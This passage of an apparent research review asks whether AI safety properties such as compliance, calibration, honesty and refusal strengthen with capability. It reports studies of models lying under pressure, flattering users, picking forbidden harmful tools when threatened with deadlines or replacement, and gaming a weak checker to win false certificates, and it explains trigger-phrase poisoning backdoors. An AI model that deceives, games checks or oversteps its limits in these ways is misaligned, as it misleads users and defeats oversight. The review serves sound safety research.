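Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. This practice has produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, but in 2025 it seemed to make models worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 math problems, each with one to three simple constraints, such as answering in Chinese or ending with a set phrase. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.71% of the problems. Size did not reliably predict performance, as Qwen3-32B scored 43.81% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 44.05%.

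The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, first on another model's worked solutions and then with rewards for correct answers. Its average math score rose from 13.59% to 32.82%, while the share of problems on which it met every constraint fell from 15.95% to 7.62%. In another experiment, they raised the limit on a model's response length during training from about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to 8,000. The math score rose from 28.73% to 39.82%, and the share of problems with every constraint met fell from 19.05% to 14.29%.

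This is a very direct case of compliance falling as a capability rises, but the fall doesn't seem to be a failure of comprehension. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, although its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The repeated constraint contained no new explanation, so a reminder was enough to raise compliance.

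Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found a similar effect without any training. They asked models to reason step by step before answering, and 13 of 14 did worse on IFEval. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The researchers reviewed the answers by hand and found that reasoning helped with fiddly requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a simple limit, or when it added something meant to help, such as an English translation in an answer that should have been entirely in another language.

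By 2026 the direction had mostly reversed, with reasoning improving compliance. Xu and colleagues found that switching reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on their format tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%, and the 9B version's from 16.0% to 28.0%. Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters without reasoning added only about 7 points. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) tested models on business question-answering and counted 1,094 violations for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning and 1,202 without. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), however, found that nearly all models complied less once a prompt held more than 15 constraints, and that the drop was steeper in reasoning models such as a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

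The older and newer results conflict less than they appear to. Fu and colleagues changed the models' training, whereas Xu and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in finished models. The newer experiment therefore shows that some current models can use reasoning to plan around constraints and check them. It doesn't show that training a model purely on mathematics no longer reduces compliance, because developers can train for both mathematics and compliance, and probably do. Li and colleagues' experiment is more comparable to the newer one, and the reversal between those two seems real, though Li and colleagues' models were mostly just told to think step by step and hadn't necessarily learned to use the steps to handle constraints.

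Compliance can also slip in a very capable model. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble with what the user wanted. He added that Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is a reviewer's judgment, not a measurement. Astra may misread requests, which would be a surprising setback for comprehension, or it may read them correctly but aim at something else that its training rewarded. The remark about graders makes the second explanation more likely.

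### Factual and moral knowledge

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that each invite a common misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. When researchers introduced it in 2021, the largest models were the least truthful. A plausible explanation is that models trained to imitate human writing also imitate its mistakes, and larger models do this better. Smaller models would then be more truthful only because they had learned fewer of the misconceptions. On this evidence, truthfulness seemed to weaken as capability grew.

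In 2024, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of the opposite sign, 81.2%, among chat models. Chat training probably contributed, since developers train chat models to give correct answers instead of continuing a text as a web page might, and the scores of base models, which had no such training, rose less steeply with capability. But base models still showed a correlation of 69.7%, so chat training can't be the whole explanation. Some of the rise may also come from the questions, which have been public for years and could be in the training data.

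A result from the same period, included in Canale's review of the research, suggested that the 2021 trend might not last. Larger models were more accurate on TruthfulQA if the prompt first set them up as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The larger models evidently had more of the right answers available but didn't produce them in plain text prediction.

The reversal makes sense if knowledge of a myth comes in stages. A weak model doesn't know the myth, a stronger one knows it and repeats it, and a still stronger one also knows that it is a myth. Truthfulness then gets worse before it gets better, and anyone who measured only the middle of this range would confidently predict that it would keep getting worse. The 2021 result was real but a poor forecast, because its cause applied only until models also learned the corrections.

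Models gain moral knowledge through the same mechanism. To predict how a court judgment or a family quarrel continues, a model has to learn what people blame each other for. Scores on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment, correlate almost as closely with training compute (81.6%) as with capability (82.2%), which suggests that models pick up this knowledge along with their other abilities. This evidence covers everyday cases where most people agree. On questions where people disagree deeply, there may be no answer for a model to converge on, so more capability may not help.

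What strengthens here is what the model knows. Whether it reports this honestly is a question about its motives.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. In symbols, for every level of confidence c,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

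Calibration is a safety property because people decide which answers to check partly by how sure the model seems. A model that is wrong a tenth of the time but sounds unsure in those cases is much safer to rely on than one that is wrong equally often and always sounds certain.

In theory, training a model to predict text should make it well calibrated. The standard training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose only two words are possible, and one comes next 70% of the time. A model that gives that word a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives it 99% has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty is high whenever the other word comes next. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities are exactly right, so a model that gets better at prediction should also get better calibrated.

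In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were better calibrated, so for a time people could reasonably count calibration as a property that strengthens with capability.

Later training can undo some of this calibration. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Developers usually train chat models on people's preferences between answers, and people may well prefer confident-sounding answers. This training also lacks the penalty that text prediction places on overconfidence.

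#### Why the choice of score matters

Two common scores give very different impressions of whether calibration improves with capability. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the model's confidence C and the outcome Y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(C-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(P_C - C)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[P_C(1-P_C)]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

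P_C is the share of answers that are right when the model's confidence is C. The calibration part is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The refinement part is small when P_C is close to 0 or 1, so a model can shrink it by being right nearly all the time. RMS calibration error, the other common score, is the square root of the calibration part alone.

Three invented models show how this works.

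| Model | Confidence | Right answers | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every question | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 99% on every question | 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| C | 90% on half, 30% on half | 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Model B has by far the best Brier score because it gets more questions right, even though it is the only one of the three that is overconfident. The same thing happens across real models, which is why Ren and colleagues got such different results from two measures of calibration on the same chat models. The correlation between accuracy and a good Brier score was 95.5%, while the correlation for RMS calibration error was 20.1%. Among base models, the figures were 98.6% and 2.5%. A developer who reports better Brier scores with each new model is therefore mostly reporting better accuracy, although the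 score is still useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model.

However, refinement measures more than accuracy. Models A and C both get 60% of answers right and are both perfectly calibrated, but only Model C's confidence shows the user which half of the answers to check. A low calibration error therefore isn't enough to make a model's confidence useful.

#### Recent results on hard questions

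RMS calibration error can also mislead, particularly on very hard tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level academic questions, and the company Scale AI publishes accuracy and calibration error for models tested on it. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these figures for May 2026. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
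|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84 |

More accurate models have clearly lower calibration errors, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between accuracy and good calibration, but this may reflect their higher accuracy rather than better-judged confidence. A model that claimed to be 85% sure of every answer would have a calibration error of 85 minus its accuracy, so its error would fall as it answered more questions correctly, even if it stayed just as sure of its wrong answers. The sum of accuracy and calibration error hardly varies with accuracy. It ranges from 82 to 97 across models that get between 4% and 46% of the questions right,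 which is roughly what one would see if confidence stayed high throughout.

The change between two OpenAI models looks similar. GPT-5 Pro had an accuracy of 31.6% and a calibration error of 49%, according to February 2026 figures in an older copy of *Humanity's Last Exam*. GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy was 13 points higher, and its calibration error was 11 points lower.

This reading is an inference, because Scale AI's figures don't include each model's average confidence. The answer key is also imperfect, so a model can seem overconfident when it is rightly sure of an answer. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. But errors of 38% or more are too large to be mostly due to the answer key, and several of these models get over half of the questions wrong while often sounding sure.

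People call a confident false statement of this kind a hallucination, and the usual way of scoring tests encourages it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. A more capable model may well have a better internal estimate of when it is guessing, but the first scheme doesn't reward it for reporting that uncertainty. So whether a model's stated confidence improves depends a good deal on how its developer scores its answers.

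### Reliability

A model can know how to do something and still sometimes fail at it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026), by researchers at Google, measured this with 544 questions about things most people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

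The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. But users who see a model succeed once tend to assume that it can do the task, and the stricter number is the relevant one for automated work.

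Reliability appears to strengthen quite steeply with capability. Twelve of the models, from small fast ones to the leaders, each got 98.5% to 100% of the question groups right in at least one try, but the share they got right consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, with the weaker models less consistent.

*EarthRecord* (2026), which tests agents on questions about changes in land from satellite images, found the same pattern. Each model attempted 226 questions three times. The six leading models were each right on some passes and wrong on others for 11 to 28 questions, compared with 83 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Luna.

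A model can be consistently wrong, though. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 33 questions at least once, and it missed 20 of those all three times. For four of the six leading models, most of the questions they missed at least once were missed on every pass. A common safeguard, running a model several times and looking for disagreement, works only when the wrong answers differ from each other. If the errors that remain in stronger models are increasingly stable, this safeguard will catch a smaller share of them.

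Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. The progress is probably real, but the way the researchers chose the questions exaggerates it. A starting question qualified only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four tries. Some of those errors were bad luck, so the same model would do somewhat better on a second attempt. Because the questions were selected for errors, the exam also can't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. Progress has also been uneven, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

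The level of reliability that safety requires also rises when people give better models longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without an error in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it does so in about 90%. If tasks become ten times as long, the error rate per step has to fall to about a tenth to keep the same chance of an error-free run.

### Which properties are secure

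Comprehension, factual knowledge and knowledge of everyday morality can safely be expected to strengthen as capability grows. A developer who wants a more capable model has to improve them, and would quickly notice if a new model had lost them. The TruthfulQA reversal is a reason not to assume steady improvement, but the eventual direction is fairly clear. Reliability should strengthen too, though a model can become more reliable per step and still make more mistakes in total.

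Compliance and calibration are better classed as neutral. Each has improved in some models and worsened in others as capability rose, depending on what the training rewarded. They seem to belong with comprehension and knowledge largely because the usual scores mix them together. Instruction-following scores also rise with understanding, and Brier scores also improve with accuracy. Predicting that the next model will be more compliant or better calibrated therefore requires evidence about how its developer trains it, not just a forecast of its capability.

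## Properties expected to stay neutral: motives, honesty and outside guarantees

Compliance and calibration turned out to depend mostly on what developers reward in training. The same is probably true of a model's motives and honesty, which count as neutral because capability doesn't determine them. Other properties are neutral because something outside the model enforces them. If a separate program checks every bridge design against the load equations, an unsafe design fails the check whether a weak or a strong model produced it.

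This difference matters for forecasts because a new round of training can make a model more or less honest, while a sound outside check keeps working until someone changes it or one of its assumptions proves false.

### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

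Chess programs show why this is plausible. A chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program plays to lose, using the same search and the same knowledge of the game. A better search makes it better at either goal but doesn't change which one it pursues. Bostrom did allow some exceptions. For example, a very simple system can't have a complicated goal, because it couldn't represent one.

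The main objection rests on three claims that some philosophers make: there are moral facts, good enough reasoning can discover them, and anyone who truly sees that an act is wrong has some motive not to do it. If all three are true, a sufficiently intelligent AI would tend to become good. The claim about motives is probably the most doubtful, since people often do things they believe are wrong. Bostrom also replied that a system could excel at prediction and planning, and be just as powerful, without being rational in the fuller sense the objection requires. That reply seems right, but it limits the thesis to skill at prediction and planning, and some people mean more than that by intelligence.

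The thesis also covers only what is possible. A very capable AI could have any goal, but the methods companies actually use might still tend to give more capable models better or worse goals, just as fast cars can be any color but may be red more often than slow ones. Only measurement can show whether the methods have such a tendency.

### Behavior under pressure

In *PropensityBench*, models' safe behavior had almost no correlation with their general quality. The researchers designed the test to limit the effect of ability on the result as much as possible. Each scenario gives an agent a job and two tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions explain that either tool would finish the job, but they warn the agent against the harmful one and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool then returns an error every time, with a note that the agent did nothing wrong. If the agent keeps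 avoiding the harmful tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or plans to replace it. It fails if it uses the harmful tool at any point.

The 12 models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average before any pressure and in 46.9% with it. The rates under pressure ran from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ignorance doesn't explain this, because when the researchers asked whether the harmful tool was allowed, the models said no more than 99% of the time. They had the relevant knowledge without enough of a motive to act on it, which is the gap that Bostrom's side of the argument relies on. (Knowing an employer's policy is much less than grasping a moral truth, of course, so this hardly refutes the philosophical objection.)

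With only 12 models, the measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.6, so it fits neutrality but doesn't rule out a moderate trend in either direction. Comparisons within model families may be more informative. Llama 3.1 did better at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion (55.4% against 66.5%, where lower is better), and o3 did better than the smaller o3-mini (10.5% against 33.2%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.0% against 68.0%).

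Some of the good behavior also depended on the harmful tool's name. When the researchers gave it a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A low score on this test may therefore reflect a reaction to alarming words more than a settled motive, and there is no obvious reason to expect that reaction to carry over to the next model.

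### Honesty and accuracy

Suppose a model tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts when it does. The model lied if it knew about the nuts, but was only inaccurate if it believed what it said. Many tests can't distinguish these cases, so a model that knows more appears more honest.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated the two with 1,500 test cases, each about a fact with a known answer. They asked the model about the fact several times in a neutral way and treated a consistent answer as its belief, B. They also gave it a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would spoil. Another model then worked out what the resulting text, S, claimed about the fact. With T for the truth, the two failures are

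$$\text{lie: } S \neq B \qquad\qquad \text{inaccuracy: } B \neq T$$

A lie also requires an intent to make someone believe S, and the researchers built that intent into the situations. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie.

Ten well-known models lied at rates from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of +87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Honesty fell with scale, so the common summary that "scale improves accuracy but not honesty" is true but too mild.

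Part of the fall may come from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief about a fact can't lie about it, and the score doesn't penalize it. Let k be the share of cases in which the model has a belief and q the share of those in which it lies. Then

$$\text{honesty score} = 1 - kq$$

A weak model that has a belief in half of the cases and lies in half of those scores 75%. A stronger model that has a belief in 90% of the cases and lies in the same share of those scores 55%. The weak model scores higher only because it has fewer beliefs to contradict, and this advantage disappears as it learns more facts. Stronger models may also be better at writing the persuasive text that the request calls for, in which case some of their lies come from following the request.

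The disposition to lie may have changed less than the score. Ren and colleagues read the negative correlation as a sign that high honesty scores come from design decisions and later training, and they found that fairly simple interventions could partly improve honesty. Both points support calling honesty neutral, but by default it probably stayed flat or declined under the training methods of the time, and these results give no sign that it improves by itself.

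Studies from 2026 mostly agree. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment with the same method, in which models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for use by the Dutch government, gave GPT-5 the best factuality score of any model it tested (0.76) and the worst honesty score (0.14). The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty, and Mistral's newer and larger models scored 0.21 against 0.41 for its Small model. But the study found a weak positive trend between factuality and honesty across all the models, so the drop among the newest models may reflect recent training choices at a few companies.

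*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested a related property: whether a model keeps its estimate under pressure from the prompt to give a more negative one. On one hospital's data, the models that were most accurate with a neutral prompt tended to shift their estimates most under pressure, and newer models shifted more than older ones. This looks more like weakening than neutrality, but the evidence comes from one dataset and a small group of models.

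*Lie to Me* (2026) found a weaker trend when it measured whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reveals what led to the answer. Among 12 models, size accounted for only 7% of the variation in faithfulness. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, while the two best models differed about sevenfold in the number of parameters they use at a time. Twelve models are too few to rule out a trend, but something other than size clearly matters more.

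Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared reasoning and truthfulness scores in 63 base models. Below about 3.5 billion parameters, models that reasoned better were less truthful, and above that size the two scores rose together. They also rose together among 34 leading models, with a correlation of +0.72. This fits the reversal on TruthfulQA. Despite the paper's title, the results aren't evidence that larger models stop lying, because the test measures whether answers are true and doesn't compare what a model says with what it believes.

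### When training sets the direction

An average near zero can mean that capability has no effect, or that it has opposite effects in different models. In the second case, the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular successor model.

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that more capable chat models flattered users more, but in Google's Gemini models the relationship between size and sycophancy reversed from one generation to the next. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts that fish for agreement or praise, and scored the answers from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, the Pro models averaged 1.46 and Flash scored 1.53. Averaging the two gaps would suggest that size barely matters, although Keough found both differences statistically reliable.

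Keough doesn't identify the cause. A change in Google's training is a natural explanation, but other things may also have changed between the generations. The study does show that sycophancy can easily change without a change in model size. Instructing the models to put truth before agreement and to challenge false premises lowered the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, a much larger difference than either gap between the models.

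The 0.06 improvement may be unreliable, because the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models under test, and its severity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with those of human raters. The larger gap in generation 2.5 is more convincing, and it matches the results of *PropensityBench*, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash.

Safety can also fall as models get larger in one family and hold steady in another. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful requests from records of real incidents, so that models couldn't have seen them in training, and compared the results with those from an older set of fixed tests.

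| Model | Safe answers to new requests | Score on older fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 1 billion parameters | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 98.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 99.1% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 98.9% | 85.3% |

In Google's Gemma-3 family, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% in the smallest model to about 15% in the two largest, but the older tests showed almost none of this increase. Deniz and colleagues read some of the answers to a separate set of attacks and found that the larger model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, by contrast, the rate stayed between about 1% and 1.5% across a thirtyfold increase in model size.

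The size of Gemma's decline is uncertain because the paper reports two different safe rates for the 27-billion-parameter model. The main results give 85.5%, but a table comparing two judges gives 13.5% under the main judge. If the lower figure is right, the decline was far steeper. Either way, nobody could have predicted both families' results from model size alone.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training, because Gemma and Qwen differ in many other ways. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) come closer in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They took models whose refusal behavior had been removed and taught them to refuse again in two ways. The standard method shows a model pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, in random order, and makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. The curriculum uses the same kind of pairs but sorts them by difficulty. A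 pair is easy if the model's own answer before this training is already close to the safe one. Training moves from easy to hard pairs in three stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced.

The researchers tried both methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With the standard method, harmful answers became much more common as the models grew. With the curriculum, they stayed between 2% and 8% at all three sizes. The curriculum's advantage was 1.6 percentage points in the smallest model, 13 in the middle one and 29 in the largest. Someone who saw only the standard method would class refusal as a weakening property, and someone who saw only the curriculum would class it as neutral. (The exponents that Canale estimated for the cost of safety have the same limitation, since each applies to one training method.)

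However, the flat line comes from a single training run at each size. In Kumar and colleagues' main experiments, which averaged three runs with slightly less training data, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 13.3% of the time with the curriculum and 38.1% with the standard method. The curriculum clearly helps, but the flat trend may not be real, and the researchers tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

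### Poisoned documents: number or share

A property can also be neutral by one measure and weaken by another. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the share of the training text that had to be poisoned fell as models grew.

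The number of documents an attacker needed to poison stayed about the same as models grew, so resistance was neutral by that measure. But resistance fell when measured as the share of the training text an attacker needed to poison, which dropped from roughly 0.0035% in the smallest model to 0.00016% in the largest. Many people had assumed that this share would stay fixed, which would have made larger models much harder to poison.

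Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters depends on what limits the people involved. An attacker who has to write and publish each document does about the same amount of work whatever the size of the model. A defender who can inspect only a million documents is less likely to find one of the 250 poisoned ones in a larger collection. The experiment used a harmless behavior and models far smaller than the leading ones, and Canale's review includes a study in which larger models were more susceptible to poisoned data. A constant number is therefore a reasonable working assumption for this type of attack, but it shouldn't be treated as a general law.

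### Certificates that a model cannot write

Outside guarantees don't depend on a model's motives. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026), language models proposed designs in five fields, including electronics and drug formulation, and ordinary code checked whether each design met its goal.

Take an electrical filter with a required cutoff frequency. The model chooses a resistance R and a capacitance C. The code calculates the frequency that they produce,

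$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi RC}$$

and compares it with the requirement. If it matches, the code issues a certificate. If it doesn't, the code returns the size of the error and the model tries again. The process can also end in a verdict of "impossible", when several different attempts all fail for the same physical reason, or "unknown", when the code doesn't cover the question.

It isn't enough to put a checker after the model, because the model may be able to choose what the checker sees. In one test the goal concerned two stars with fixed masses of 36 and 29 times that of the sun, and the task was to verify that their chirp mass was 50. Chirp mass is a quantity that astronomers use to describe gravitational waves:

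$$M_c = \frac{(m_1 m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1 + m_2)^{1/5}}$$

The true answer is 28.1, so the system should refuse. In the weaker of two designs, the model supplied the masses to the checker, so it could swap in a different pair whose chirp mass really was 50 and receive a correct certificate for the wrong stars. On three problems of this kind, the model obtained false certificates in 10 of 15 trials. In the stronger design, the code read the masses from the goal and calculated the chirp mass, and the model could not change the masses or the calculation. Vyas and Stoev found no false certificates in 80 trials with this design.

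They also varied the model. With the stronger design, Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained certificates for 44 of 50 achievable goals and Llama 3.3 70B for 33, and neither obtained a false one on 25 impossible goals. Greater capability made the system more useful without making its certificates less trustworthy, as we would expect from a neutral guarantee. With the weaker design, Gemini obtained two false certificates on the same 25 goals, Llama 3.3 70B one, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B none, because it never reached a verdict. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they fit the idea that the weaker design was safe only with a model unable to exploit it. If so, what looked like an outside guarantee depended on the model's inability.

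Eighty trials without a failure would be modest evidence by themselves, since a true failure rate of 1% or 2% could easily produce the same result. The better reason for confidence is that the model cannot write the value that the code certifies. But this covers only what the code calculates. A drug formulation can satisfy the equations for how its particles attract and repel each other and still clump in the laboratory because of forces the equations leave out.

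### Proofs about software

Formal verification applies the same division of labor to computer programs. Someone states the desired property exactly, for example that a program never reads memory outside its own region, and describes the program and the machine it runs on in a formal language. A person or an AI then writes a proof, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker, which is a fairly small program, examines each step and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

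Checking the proof takes no ingenuity, even if finding it took a great deal. Users don't have to trust whoever wrote it, because a correct checker will reject any supposed proof of a false theorem, even one written by a brilliant and hostile AI.

Greater capability should reduce the labor needed for such proofs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, and an AI that could write most of a proof would save much of that work. Its proof would be exactly as strong as one a person wrote, so the strength of each guarantee doesn't depend on capability, but the number of guarantees people can obtain should rise with it.

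The theorems cover less than the phrase "proved secure" suggests. For example, a theorem might establish that a program can't crash with a memory error if it runs as a single thread and its input is below a set size. That theorem doesn't cover larger inputs or multiple threads, and it doesn't rule out other failures, such as sending a user's files to the wrong person.

Every such theorem has the form

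$$A \Rightarrow G$$

where G is the guarantee and A stands for the assumptions. The implication holds at any level of capability. Whether A is true is a question about the world, and a proof can't answer it. For instance, a proof of memory safety normally assumes that memory keeps the values a program stores in it. In 2014 researchers described an attack, now known as Rowhammer, that breaks this assumption on many real chips. By reading certain rows of memory over and over, a program can flip bits in neighboring rows that it has no permission to touch. The proofs were still valid, but they no longer protected anyone using those chips.

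A more capable system is better at finding assumptions in a proof that were already false, though it doesn't make true ones false. A proof is useful in practice because it leaves people with fewer things to worry about, and when those things are hardware, people can test or replace them.

### Cryptography

Cryptographic guarantees look like mathematical ones, but most of them include an assumption about what people and machines are unable to do. RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, begins with two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product:

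$$n = p \times q$$

Anyone can use n to check a signature, but making one requires information that people only know how to get from the primes p and q. Multiplying the primes takes an instant, but ordinary computers would take far too long to recover them from a large enough n with any published method. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist.

A typical security proof in cryptography shows that anyone who could break a certain system could also solve a certain hard problem. That theorem is neutral, but the guarantee also depends on the belief that no living mathematician or future AI can solve the problem. This belief is much sturdier than a claim that one particular model can't do something, since experts have attacked these problems for decades and users can choose longer keys to gain a margin of safety. Growing capability could still overturn it.

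One exception is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length. Someone who intercepts the result learns nothing about the message except its length, even with unlimited computing power. The key must be truly random, secret and never reused, so people seldom find the method practical.

Confidence that RSA keys of a given length are secure has weakened over time. Researchers factored a 768-bit RSA number in 2009, and the US standards agency NIST stopped allowing new signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013, although nobody had publicly factored a properly made key of that length by then. This safety margin allows for faster computers and better factoring methods, and an AI that found a better method would reduce it. A computer that runs only programs with a valid signature is safe from a hostile program only as long as nobody, including the AI it is meant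 to restrain, can forge a signature.

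## Guarantees that rest on what a model cannot do

AI companies have often justified releasing a model by arguing that it can't do the dangerous thing. This is similar to the argument for trusting RSA, but with much less support. A model's inability can be very good evidence that it is safe, but the company's next model is usually more capable, so the same argument may not apply to it.

### The parts of an inability argument

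A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could write them. An AI safety case covers a fixed period of use and must show that the chance of a catastrophe in that period is below some limit, such as 0.1%.

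The paper divides the possible arguments into four categories and explains them with the example of how someone might show that a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | Why the AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is a baby who can't walk | It can't cause the harm in any realistic setting |
| Control | The robber is in jail | It can't get past the restrictions around it |
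| Trustworthiness | The robber is firmly committed to obeying the law | It could cause the harm but reliably doesn't |
| Deference | A security manager with good judgment vouches for it | A credible AI adviser vouches for it |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first and to move down this list as models improved.

An inability argument starts with a harm, for example that people with little training use a model to make a known biological weapon. The developer names an ability that the harm requires, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work, and sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the risk stops being acceptable. Testing for the ability directly could be dangerous, so testers give the model safer proxy tasks that it should manage if it has the ability. The reasoning is

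$$\text{harm} \Rightarrow \text{ability above the threshold} \Rightarrow \text{passes the test}$$

so a model that fails the test can't cause the harm. A model that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than making one.

A model may have a dangerous ability and still fail the test for it, or there may be a way to cause the harm without that ability. The developer therefore leaves a margin between the test result and the threshold, and sets an expiry condition, which states when the conclusion stops applying.

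The main advantage of this argument is that it doesn't require knowing the model's goals. Clymer and colleagues rated it strong on practicality and on how much confidence it can give, but weak on how well it extends to very powerful systems. An AI that could do half of the mental work in a large economy would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities that the argument assumes it lacks. The guarantee therefore weakens as capability grows, which fits Ren and colleagues' finding that general capability correlates strongly with weapons knowledge.

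### The elicitation gap

A test shows what a model did with the prompts and tools the testers gave it. The model may be able to do more with better ones, and this difference is called the elicitation gap. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a benchmark of software flaws called buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5%. Other researchers then built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, and the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. If a developer had set the danger threshold at 50%, better scaffolding alone would have taken the model past it.

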